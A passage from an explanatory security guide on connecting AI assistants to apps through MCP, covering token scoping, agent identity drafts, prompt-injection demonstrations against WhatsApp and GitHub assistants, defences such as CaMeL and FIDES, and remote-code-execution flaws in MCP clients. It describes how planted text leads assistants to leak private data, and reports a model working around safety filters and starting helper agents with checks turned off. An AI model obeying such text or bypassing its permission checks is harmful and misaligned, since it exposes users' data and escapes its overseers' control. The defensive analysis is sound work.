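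Writing the check by hand is risky. The address checks in mcp-fetch-server contained an SSRF flaw, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026). Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw. The MCP guidance warns developers against writing their own address checks because the same address can be written in many forms that a home-made check may miss.

The best fix is to have the model choose from a fixed set of destinations instead of supplying an address. If an app has to fetch arbitrary pages, its operator should send the traffic through a separate filter that blocks internal addresses, including those reached through redirects. Internal services should also require their own credentials. Chat platforms need the same protection because, during account linking, they fetch several addresses that a hostile MCP server can choose.

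### What makes a stolen token less useful

Naming a token's audience limits where a thief can use it, and a short lifetime limits how long they can use it. If somebody copies a token at a random moment, half its lifetime remains on average, or 5 minutes for a ten-minute token and 15 days for a thirty-day one. Platforms get new access tokens with a longer-lived credential called a refresh token, which they must guard more carefully. MCP recommends short lifetimes, but as the NSA points out, the core specification doesn't require expiry or rotation.

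A narrow scope limits what the thief can do. Users of GitHub's MCP server often grant it access to all their repositories, public and private, and the NSA cites a demonstration in which a tool could copy private content into a public repository. *Securing an MCP Server on ASP.NET Core* (Kovalenko, 2026) describes a server for expense claims that uses one permission for reading claims and another for approving payments. The server checks the second permission when the request arrives and again just before the payment. Hiding the approval tool from people who lack the permission wouldn't be enough, because anyone who knows a tool's name can try to call it.

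Ordinary scopes are often too coarse to specify a single website or payment. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let a token carry structured details of what it permits, as *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) explains. If the repository doesn't support them, its MCP server can keep a list of the websites the assistant may access.

The app can also require *proof of possession*. The authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the platform's public key into the token, and the platform signs each request with the matching private key, so a token copied from a log is useless by itself. The app should also reject old or repeated signatures, or a thief could record a signed request and send it again. These checks don't help if the attacker controls the platform, because the attacker can then use it to sign any request.

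### Whose identity should the assistant use?

An assistant can use Dana's identity, in which case its requests to the repository appear to come from her, or it can have its own identity, as a member of staff does.

Borrowing a user's token works with almost every service today. The repository already limits which websites Dana may edit, so the assistant can't go beyond them, and closing her account cuts off both her and the assistant. But the assistant can also do anything else Dana can do within the token's scope, and nobody can tell its edits from hers. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that replaying a user's token destroys the accountability that made OAuth valuable.

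If the assistant has its own identity, it can have fewer rights than Dana, and the firm can switch it off without affecting her. It can also do a nightly job that no particular person is responsible for. The danger is that it becomes another shared service account. If the assistant is allowed to edit every website, an intern could ask it to change one that the intern isn't allowed to edit. An agent's identifier may also compromise privacy by revealing something about the person behind it, a question Flanagan (2026) raises in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

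For work that Dana requests, the better choice is a token that names both. A procedure called *token exchange* produces one:

1. The assistant obtains a token for Dana in the usual way.
2. It presents that token to the authorisation server together with a credential of its own.
3. The authorisation server checks both and issues a new token for the repository, with Dana as the *subject* and the assistant as the *actor*.

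The repository should then permit an action only if Dana and the assistant are both allowed to do it and the token's scope covers it. If the assistant passes the task to a second agent, another exchange adds that agent to the record. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) reports that the most common configuration error occurs at the second step, where the authorisation server should check that Dana's first token was meant for the assistant, but administrators often set it to check for the final destination instead.

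A complete record doesn't restrict anything by itself. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that token exchange doesn't automatically reduce permissions at each handover. A token that allows reading documents and sending email also allows emailing those documents to a stranger. The firm has to set those limits separately.

### Agent identity standards in late 2026

Developers can already use resource indicators and token exchange, which are published standards, but most of the work aimed specifically at AI agents is still in draft. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares several proposals, including two unrelated ones that are both called AAuth. Much of this work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Its OAuth group held a series of meetings on these questions in the autumn, but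 a proposal under discussion there is not yet an accepted standard (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), written with co-authors from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, is the draft closest to use in a chat product. A service decides once to trust a platform. The platform then signs a statement naming a particular agent, and the service grants that agent access under the service's own policy, so an administrator doesn't have to register each agent. The draft does not cover agents acting on behalf of a user. Anthropic began supporting the draft in beta in December, according to *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026).

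Signed requests from web agents are most developed in shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a signed record tied to the transaction's contents, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants authenticate an agent.

| Proposal | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAuth (Hardt) | Authorising AI agents | Draft, and an input to work at the OpenID Foundation |
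| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Extending OAuth to AI agents | Draft |
| AI Identity Management System | Identity for AI agents | In progress in an IETF working group |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Letting an agent request access as itself | Individual draft with no formal IETF standing; in beta at Anthropic |
| Agent Payments Protocol and Trusted Agent Protocol | Proving to a seller that a payment or agent is genuine | Industry protocols, limited to commerce |

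A small firm shouldn't choose a repository connector because it supports a particular draft standard, since drafts may change or disappear. It can reasonably ask whether the vendor checks that each access token was issued for the service receiving it, and whether it can record the user and the agent separately, because published standards already cover both.

### One call from the firm's assistant

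Dana asks the assistant to correct the opening hours on a bakery's website. The firm lets the assistant propose changes to that site but not publish them. The platform sends the request to the repository's MCP server with a token, which should contain the following.

| Part of the token | Value in this call | What the server checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The repository's authorisation server | The signature is valid and the issuer is the expected one |
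| Subject | Dana's account identifier | Her account is active and may edit the bakery's site |
| Actor | The firm's assistant on the chat platform | The firm has approved it |
| Audience | The exact address of this MCP server | The address is the server's own |
| Permission | Propose changes to the bakery's site | It covers this tool and this website |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | The time hasn't passed |
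| Key | Fingerprint of the platform's public key | The signature on the request matches it |
| Token identifier | A random number | Nobody has revoked the token |

If any check fails, the server refuses the call and records the reason. If all succeed, it uses its own separate token to create the proposed change in the repository, and writes a log entry with these items:

- the time, and a request number that also appears in the platform's log
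- Dana as the user and the assistant as the actor
- the token's identifier and audience, but never the token itself
- the tool, the website and the file
- a fingerprint of the proposed text
- the decision, the permission that allowed it, and the number of the resulting change

The fingerprint is a compromise between the NSA's recommendation to log the exact parameters of every call and Kovalenko's warning against filling logs with tokens and sensitive arguments. For a website edit, the repository already stores the full text, so a fingerprint is enough to match the log to the change. A fingerprint would not hide a phone number well, because someone could compute the fingerprint of every possible number and compare each with the one in the log.

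The firm can test much of this with its test account. The server should refuse a request with no token, one with an expired token, and one with a valid token for a different service. The reviewer should then make one edit by hand and one through the assistant, and ask the vendor for both log entries. If the entries look the same, the repository records only Dana, and the firm will have to rely on the platform's log to tell the edits apart.

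Even a complete log entry can't show whether Dana or a customer's email prompted the assistant to make the change.

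## Limiting what text from one app can make the model do with another

If a sentence in the bakery's email, rather than a request from Dana, leads the assistant to change the website, the token still passes every check. Better credentials can't prevent this, because the problem arises when the model decides what to request, before the token is checked.

Greshake and colleagues gave an early account of such attacks in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). The hostile text can be in a tool description, which can affect the model even if it never calls the tool. It can also be in a document or an app's reply, either of which may contain text from people the firm has never dealt with. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add the assistant's stored memory to these sources, because text from one conversation can influence a later one through it.

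### The WhatsApp and GitHub demonstrations

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes two experiments on assistants connected to WhatsApp. In one, the researchers also connected their own server, which offered a trivial tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it but changed the second time the server started. The new description altered how the model used WhatsApp, and the assistant sent the user's chat history to a number the researchers had chosen. The model never had to call the researchers' tool. Sandboxing their server would not have prevented this, because the server only supplied text.

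The platform didn't tell the user that the description had changed. Pinning the description would have detected the change. The platform did ask the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation window identified the recipient only by a phone number and showed the whole message only if the user scrolled. A platform can fix the window by showing the contact's name and the full message.

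In the other experiment, the user didn't have to install anything hostile. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the assistant read it while listing recent chats and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder than the one through a tool description, but anyone with the user's phone number could have tried it. Invariant Labs suggests it was harder because training may lead models to give tool results less weight than descriptions, and because results are less prominent in the context.

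Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes an attack on an account that the researchers set up with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained hostile text. When the user asked the assistant to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and put details from them into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could see them. The details included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary. By default, the platform asked the user to confirm each tool call, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

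Every app in the GitHub demonstration was genuine, so a review for impostor apps would have found none. Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server, and recommends that platforms restrict each session to one repository. A token for only the public repository would also have prevented the leak, because it would have given the assistant no access to private data.

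GitHub (2025) responded in August with a narrower measure. Its remote server now scans tool calls that involve public repositories and blocks any that contain an exposed credential, unless the user overrides the block. GitHub warns that this doesn't stop leaks of other data. The scan would not have blocked this salary leak, because a salary isn't a credential.

Microsoft 365 Copilot has had the same weakness. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. It has since been patched.

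In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions behind the GitHub leak: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send information out. The WhatsApp experiments met the same conditions.

| Demonstration | Who could supply the text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, through a tool description | Publisher of another connected server | Chat history | A WhatsApp message |
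| WhatsApp, through an incoming message | Anyone with the user's number | Contacts | A WhatsApp message |
| GitHub | Anyone with a GitHub account | Private repositories | A proposed change that anyone can read |

In the last two rows, a single app met all three conditions. The firm's mail also meets all three if the assistant can send messages, because strangers can email the firm and the contents of its mail are private. This would still be true if the firm disconnected the charts app.

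### How often current models resist

Newer models follow hostile text much less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test against 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. The attacks tried to make the model steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. VentureBeat gives figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. For results that cover several attempts, the table shows the chance that at least one succeeds.

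| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, coding, tools and computer use, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same set of attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
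| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |

The tests differ too much to compare the two companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The Opus figures are still useful because they show how much the setting and the number of attempts matter. One model withstood 200 attempts in one environment, but most attackers succeeded against it in another.

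The attackers in the GPT-6 Astra test could retry, but only with a fixed collection of attacks from the first half of 2026. They could not rewrite an attack after seeing Astra's answers, so a patient attacker would probably succeed more than 8.5% of the time. The 8.5% is also an average over attacks that Gray Swan picked for the test, so it isn't the chance that an ordinary email takes over Dana's assistant.

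In OpenAI's own automated tests, the share of indirect attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train and test GPT-6 Astra, so the score partly reflects how well Astra learned to resist GPT-Red. In another test, the models came across hostile instructions on a simulated message board while browsing. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

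Even a very low failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. At 99.79% resistance, if attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 3% for 15 attempts and 50% for 330. A sender can easily write 330 emails. But attempts are probably not independent, judging by the Opus figures. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, practically every attacker would have succeeded long before the 200th attempt, yet about a fifth did not. Some situations must be much harder to attack than others, and the firm can't tell whether its own is one of them.

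Filters that look for hostile text also help, but they don't catch every attack. Invariant Labs found that many off-the-shelf detectors missed the GitHub attack. Qu and colleagues note that published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Several research groups have therefore tried to limit what the assistant can do if the model is fooled.

### A separate environment for each app

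In an ordinary assistant, one model reads every app's text and can call every app. Wu, Roesner and colleagues, in *SECGPT*, propose giving each app a model and a memory of its own. They call each of these isolated environments a *spoke*, and a trusted component called the *hub* sits between them. The same team later developed the design under the name IsolateGPT. It handles a request as follows:

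1. The user's request goes to the hub, which decides whether it needs an app and starts a spoke for that app.
2. The model in the spoke works on the request with the context it needs.
3. If it needs another app, it sends a message in a fixed format to the hub. The hub passes the message on only with the user's permission.
4. The spoke returns its answer to the hub, which shows it to the user.

The researchers tested this with two invented ride-sharing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride, and a user who wanted the cheaper ride. Metro Hail's fare was $51.80 and Quick Ride's was $57. Quick Ride's description contained text meant to make the model add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. An assistant without isolation did so and booked Quick Ride, which cost the user $5.20 more. SecGPT booked Metro Hail, because the description could affect only the model in Quick Ride's spoke.

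If the hub is sound and the user makes sensible decisions about permission, the design guarantees that apps affect each other only through messages visible to the hub. Wu and colleagues report that SecGPT completed all the test tasks that used one app or several apps separately, and 95% of those in which apps had to work together. Accuracy on questions that needed no app fell by about 1%. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for three-quarters of the tested queries.

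Separation by app doesn't help much when one app contains the hostile text, the private data and a way to send that data out. The GitHub attack could have happened entirely inside a GitHub spoke. To prevent it, the platform would need a separate environment for each repository, much like the rule of one repository per session. The design also suits tasks with few exchanges between apps. If Dana wants the assistant to switch between mail and code all afternoon, she will have to either answer many permission requests or grant a standing permission that removes most of the protection.

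### Fixing the plan before reading the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that separates the user's request from everything else. One model, the planner, reads only the request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls and how data should move between them. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and documents and only extracts values the program needs, such as a date. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

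Hostile text therefore can't add a step or choose a different tool, because the model that reads it can't change the plan. But the text can still change a value the plan uses. If the plan is to send a file to the address given in an email, the attacker may be able to supply the address. The policy has to prevent this, for instance by allowing only recipients on an approved list.

Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with fully protecting both the choice of actions and the flow of data. The guarantee depends on the tools doing what they declare and on somebody having written the right policies. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as mail, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an assistant without the defence.

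That modest loss partly reflects the kind of tasks in the test. CaMeL is poorly suited to tasks where the next step depends on the data's contents, such as tracing a fault through a series of error messages. An assistant can't plan which file to open second if it learns the name only by reading the first. Other designs, such as DRIFT, relax the separation to handle these tasks. DRIFT also starts from a plan based on the user's request, but has a language model judge whether departures from it are acceptable. Qu and colleagues rate its protection as partial, since an attacker may be able to fool the judging model too.

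### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the model plan as it goes but attaches two labels to all the data the model handles. One label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other records who may see it.

When the assistant combines two pieces of data, software labels the result to show whether it is trusted and who may read it. The result is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. Suppose Dana and the bakery may read an email, and Dana and her colleagues may read a source file. Only Dana may read a text that draws on both. If hostile wording in the email leads the model to put the source file into a reply to the bakery, the software blocks the reply because the bakery isn't allowed to read the file.

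The trust label restricts actions in a similar way. Once the planning model has read a stranger's email, its later decisions count as untrusted, and a policy can block them from changing a website. If this rule applied to everything, the assistant would soon be unable to do anything useful. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name without showing it to the planner, which can still pass the text to a tool. If the planner needs a fact from the text, a separate model without tools can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

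FIDES guarantees that no data flow or action forbidden by the policy takes place, whatever the model outputs, provided that the labels and policies are correct and the tools are trustworthy. Costa and colleagues found that it could complete a broad range of AgentDojo tasks under these conditions. Writing the policies may be the largest burden. Qu and colleagues point out that somebody has to write one by hand for each tool, which is impractical for a marketplace with thousands of tools. It would be feasible for the firm's three apps if the platform offered the feature. FIDES can't serve a task that requires the assistant to act freely on what a stranger has written, because the policy forbids that.

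The labels also need to be more detailed than a list of approved recipients. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a report on a fault and the assistant emails it to a teammate. Hostile text in a log file causes the report to include stored credentials. The user asked for the email and chose the recipient, so only a label on the credentials would reveal the problem. The labels must also persist between sessions, or an attacker could use the assistant's memory to get around them.

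### A catalogue of patterns and a rule of thumb

Most developers won't build a full system like CaMeL or FIDES. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects six simpler or more general designs. They share the principle that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

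| Pattern | How it limits the model | What it can't serve |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any task that depends on what a tool returns |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Plans that must change along the way |
| Map and reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which other software or another model combines | Tasks that need free comparison of the full texts |
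| Dual model | A model with tools directs another that reads untrusted text but has no tools | Plans that depend on the text's full meaning |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps are unknown at the start |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text, such as the user's wording, once the model no longer needs it | Later steps that need the removed text |

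All six patterns rely on the developer to identify serious actions in advance, and all trade flexibility for protection. The catalogue uses case studies and has no common measure of how many tasks each pattern rules out. Some patterns give up almost no flexibility when used for the right task. For example, Dana can find the complaints among 200 emails with a model that reads one email at a time and can answer only "yes" or "no". A hostile email can then corrupt only its own answer.

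Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quicker test for someone who approves connections rather than builds them. In any one session, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes text from untrusted sources
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three properties, it also needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's trifecta, but its last property also covers changes an assistant makes, so the rule would apply to an assistant that damages a client's website without leaking anything.

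The rule depends on someone classifying the sources and powers correctly. It requires no extra computation, but it rules out many tasks unless a person is present. Even Dana's chart request from the start has all three properties, because the assistant reads emails written by customers, has access to a private mailbox, and sends figures to another company. Restricting the charts app to nine numbers limits how much can leak, but the assistant is still sending data to another company. The rule also doesn't guarantee that an assistant with only two of the properties is safe. One that can only read private mail may still give Dana a false summary of it.

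### Intent-to-execution integrity

Each of these designs defines safety in its own way, so a buyer can't easily tell what a combination of them would leave open. Qu and colleagues propose a single standard in 2026, *intent-to-execution integrity*. They compare an assistant to a compiler, which should produce a program that does what the source code says. An assistant should likewise produce actions that match what the user meant, and for this it needs four properties at once:

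- **Instruction integrity:** every action goes back to an instruction from the authenticated user, and not to text planted by someone else.
- **Data flow integrity:** data reaches only destinations that its origin permits.
- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant text doesn't sway the assistant's conclusions.
- **Tool integrity:** each app does only what it declares.

The argument that these four properties are enough is that they cover everything an assistant does. At any moment, it is reasoning about data, constructing a tool call, or having a tool carry out the call. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, instruction integrity protects the choice of call, data flow integrity protects the call's contents, and tool integrity protects the execution.

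Judgment integrity has a formal definition. Let *q* be the user's question, *d* the data the assistant must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its conclusion. Let δ be an addition to the data that doesn't affect the right answer. Then the conclusion must stay the same with the addition:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

If Dana asks which complaint is the most serious, a customer shouldn't be able to move their complaint to the top of the list just by adding that everyone considers it urgent. But it is hard to decide what counts as irrelevant, because urgency may be a real reason to put a complaint first, and reasonable people would disagree about many such cases.

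Qu and colleagues assessed eleven defences, and none fully provides all four properties. CaMeL provides instruction and data flow integrity but does not protect judgment or tools. No system guarantees judgment integrity, and it is hard to see how separation could, because the assistant has to read the complaints to rank them. Defences built for OpenClaw protect better against malicious tools, mainly by confining them, but only partly cover the other properties.

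The proposal is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own. It answers the objection that its standard is unattainable in practice by comparing the standard to formal verification, where an exact goal is useful long before anyone can reach it for large programs. The argument seems fair for comparing products, since a vendor that claims to have solved prompt injection can at least say which of the four properties it means.

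### Better training or limits outside the model?

Among other things, OpenAI trains its models to recognise and withstand injected instructions, aiming for "judgment that generalizes to new situations." Better training improves every connection without anyone having to write a policy for each tool. A better-trained model can also take on open-ended tasks that CaMeL would refuse. For judgments such as ranking complaints, training is close to the only defence available. OpenAI has made progress with this approach, as the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell by about two-thirds from one of its models to the next.

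Invariant Labs argues that training can't be enough because what counts as a violation depends on the deployment. Copying text from one repository to another is routine at one firm and a serious leak at another, and the model may have no way to tell which applies. Even a perfectly obedient model would have this problem if nobody had told it the firm's rules. This point holds even though Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, and so has an interest in the conclusion, and even though its demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, a May 2025 model that would do badly against current ones.

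Limits enforced outside the model also guard against mistakes that involve no injected text, because a rule that blocks a data transfer works the same way whether the cause is a hostile email or a misunderstanding. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on deliberately difficult workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The model disclosed data improperly in 4.5% of the relevant tests, even when given a policy on when to ask for confirmation. The rate in everyday use should be lower because these tests were designed to be hard.

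The model must not be able to turn off or bypass these limits, because a permission check it can turn off is just another instruction to it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started helper agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But an attacker who could provoke the same behaviour could exploit it.

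The companies do both. OpenAI added monitoring to every use of tools in Astra's public release, although it considers the model significantly more robust than its predecessor. The remaining disagreement is about how tight the outside limits should be. For the firm, the answer can depend on the action. It can reasonably rely on the model's training for sorting complaints, because Dana will notice a silly ranking and lose only a few minutes. It shouldn't rely on training alone for publishing a client's website or sending out private mail, where one successful attack in several hundred attempts would be enough to cause harm.

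### One email and one edit under two designs

The bakery emails the firm its new opening hours. Dana asks the assistant to read the latest email from the bakery and update the hours on its website. As before, the assistant may propose changes to the site but can't publish them.

SecGPT runs each app in a separate environment, called a spoke. The model in the mail spoke reads the email and sends the hours to the hub. The hub asks Dana for permission and then passes the hours to the repository's spoke, where another model makes the edit.

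With a fixed plan, as in CaMeL, the planner sees only Dana's request. It writes these steps:

1. Find the latest email from the bakery's known address.
2. Have the model without tools extract an opening and a closing time for each day.
3. Open the file with the hours in the bakery's repository.
4. Replace the times and propose the change.

The table shows what happens with different emails.

| The email contains | Separate environments | Fixed plan |
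|---|---|---|
| Only the new hours | The edit goes ahead once Dana gives permission | The edit goes ahead |
| Text that tries to change another client's site | The mail spoke may ask for the change, and Dana has to notice and refuse | No step allows it |
| Text that tries to forward other clients' mail | The mail spoke could do it, unless sending also needs permission | No step allows it |
| False hours | The wrong hours reach the proposed change | The wrong hours reach the proposed change |
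| An honest request for a new holiday page as well | The assistant can do it with Dana's permission | The assistant leaves it out until Dana asks for it |

The fixed plan is safer for this request because Dana already knows what she wants done. Its second step also lets only a time of day pass from the email to the code, which prevents the email from passing along a hidden instruction or a piece of a program, as it could in a free-text summary. SecGPT could get some of the same protection if the messages between its spokes could contain only times.

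If Dana had asked the assistant to do whatever the email says, CaMeL could not have planned the work. Qu and colleagues would count such a request as a delegation, which authorises what the email asks for within the scope Dana set, but she would not have set one. She would do better to read the email and specify the change herself.

Neither design can verify the hours, so an impostor who controls the bakery's mailbox can still have the shop listed as closed on Saturdays. Only someone who checks the proposed change with the bakery would discover that it is false.

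If the firm's platform offers neither design, Dana can get much of the benefit by hand, which adds perhaps a minute to a job like this. She opens a conversation with read-only access to mail and no other app, turns off the assistant's memory, and asks for the hours. Then she starts a new conversation with only the bakery's repository connected and types the hours in rather than pasting the assistant's answer, since pasted text could include the hostile wording. Each conversation stays within the Rule of Two, because the first can't send or change anything and the second doesn't have access to the email.

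## Containing code that a tool call can run

In the bakery example, the worst the assistant could do was propose a bad edit, but tools that run programs can do more damage. A calculation tool may run code that the model has just written, and a local app is a program on the user's machine. If an attacker can choose or alter such a program, a tool call can lead to remote code execution.

### Four routes to malicious code execution

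The published cases follow four routes, and closing one does little to close the others.

| Route | What goes wrong | Boundary that failed | General fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | An app runs code that the model wrote under an outsider's influence | Between outsiders' text and the program that runs code | Offer a narrow function instead, or run the code in a sandbox |
| Unchecked parameter | A value from the model or an app becomes part of an operating system command | Between data and command | Check the value and pass it separately from the command |
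| Start-up configuration | An outsider changes the setting that names the local program to start | Between settings and the power to start programs | Let outside input select only from commands that a trusted person has set up |
| Malicious app | The user installs an app that its author wrote to do harm | Between the publisher and the user's machine | Check apps before installing them, and run them in a sandbox |

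The first route needs an *interpreter*, a program such as Python that runs code as it reads it. The second usually needs a *shell*, which is an interpreter for operating system commands. A shell splits a line of text into the name of a program and its inputs. If an app pastes a web address into that line, characters in the address can start a second command.

Unlike prompt injection, this problem can be fixed completely if the developer starts the program without a shell and passes the address as a separate input.

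On the fourth route, as with the ClawHub skills, checking parameters achieves nothing because the program does exactly what its author intended.

### Generated code and the LLMSmith study

*Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a web app that solves mathematical problems by having a model write code for each one and then running that code. A user who words a "problem" cleverly could make the app run code that encrypts its database or returns the database's contents, even with the app working as its developer designed it.

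Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, gave early evidence of how often real products were open to this. Their system, LLMSmith, worked in three stages:

1. It searched the source code of 11 frameworks, which are sets of ready-made parts for building apps on a chat model. It looked for chains of calls that lead from a function developers commonly use to one that runs code. It found 51 such chains in about 20 seconds, with a false positive rate of 13.7%.
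2. It looked for apps that might use the risky functions. Some came from public code repositories, and others from app markets, where the researchers searched for keywords taken from the first group's descriptions.
3. It tested 51 apps by sending them prompts. The tests had to distinguish real execution from invention, because a model can make up a program's output. One app displayed lines from a file that it had no ability to open.

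The researchers found 20 flaws in the frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one let attackers read and write arbitrary files. Developers confirmed 17 of the flaws. Seventeen of the 51 apps failed the tests. Sixteen of those ran the researchers' code and one ran their database commands.

A third is a high share, but the researchers had picked apps that looked likely to run code, so the figure is weak evidence about apps in general. The models also date from 2023, and current ones would refuse more of these prompts. The missing boundary is the more lasting finding, because a single harmful answer from the model can compromise an app that runs whatever it receives.

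The researchers showed on local copies of vulnerable apps that one person's request could harm later users. They altered an app's files so that it gave other users false answers or copied the keys those users typed in. Eight of the 11 framework teams replied within a day or two, but repairs often took a long time. Some app developers added protection within two hours, while seven reports received no answer.

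Similar flaws have kept appearing. In 2024, JFrog described one in Vanna.AI, a library for querying data (listed as CVE-2024-5565 in the public catalogue of software flaws). *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities from systems that use language models and the software around them.

Scanning generated code before running it is a weak substitute for a sandbox. Langflow, the workflow tool with the automatic login problem, scanned the components its assistant wrote. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution* reports that signed-in users could get past the checks and run their own code.

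### Parameters that reach the operating system

The testing tool MCP Inspector accepted inputs without verifying them, so a specially written message could make it run an attacker's code (CVE-2025-49596). The NSA says version 0.14.1 fixes the flaw and mentions no attacks that used it.

Several other flaws involve the address of a sign-in page. When a user links an account, the MCP server sends the platform this address, and a desktop platform then has the operating system open it in a browser. A hostile server can send an address that does something other than open a sign-in page.

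In July 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a proxy between platforms and remote servers (CVE-2025-6514). According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), an address from a malicious server reached the command line. Users of mcp-remote can check their installed version against the CVE entry.

Obsidian Security found related problems in many MCP clients and reported them between June and August 2025:

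| Products | What the client failed to prevent | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry Studio (CVE-2025-54074) and Gemini-CLI | Text in the address becoming a command on Windows | Remote code execution |
| VS Code and Windsurf | Opening a file instead of a web page | A program running on the user's machine |
| Smithery.ai, Lutra.ai and Glue.ai | The address running a script in the browser | Theft of data or sign-in credentials |
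| MCP Inspector | A browser script sending commands to its background process | Remote code execution |

The makers of Cherry Studio and Gemini-CLI fixed their products promptly, as did the three companies in the third row. Obsidian says most vendors had released patches by the time it published, and it reports no attacks on real users.

A remote server normally has to influence the model before it can affect the user's machine. These flaws let the server bypass the model, so setting the plan in advance or training the model to resist hostile text would not have helped.

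The same problem appeared in 2026 in OpenCode, a coding assistant. It affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows and on the Linux environment built into Windows. The attack worked only if the attacker controlled a remote server that the developer had added and the developer started signing in to it. The server could have been legitimate when the developer added it, because an attacker might later take it over or acquire its domain.

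Pillar Security reported the flaw on 29 August, and OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, fixed it in version 1.18.33 on 28 September. The effective fix was a newer version of the component that opens the browser. Poireault (2026) explains in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that accepting only ordinary web addresses would not have been enough, because such an address could still carry a command. Current Model Context Protocol guidance requires clients to restrict the types of address they open and not to open them through a shell.

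Anomaly didn't publish a security advisory or request a catalogue number, so scanners won't warn people who still run an old version, and they have to check the version themselves. Anomaly's policy places MCP servers that a user configures "outside our trust boundary." That is reasonable for local servers, which already run on the user's machine, but a developer who adds a remote server hasn't agreed to let it run programs on their machine.

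### Langflow's run of flaws

Langflow had flaws on several of the four routes in 2026. Its vulnerability reports go to IBM, whose notices cover a wide range of versions.

| Published in 2026 | What an attacker could do | Account needed | Versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Run commands through MCP settings, or read files on the server | For most of the flaws | 1.0.0 to 1.10.3 | 1.11.0 |
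| 28 October | Bypass authentication, run code or obtain credentials | Not for the two critical flaws | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 1.13.0 |
| 3 December | Read or alter stored data, or disrupt the service | Yes | 1.0.0 to 1.13.0 | 1.13.1 |

IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* covers the July flaws. Langflow did not properly check the field that names the program to start, and its list of forbidden settings was incomplete.

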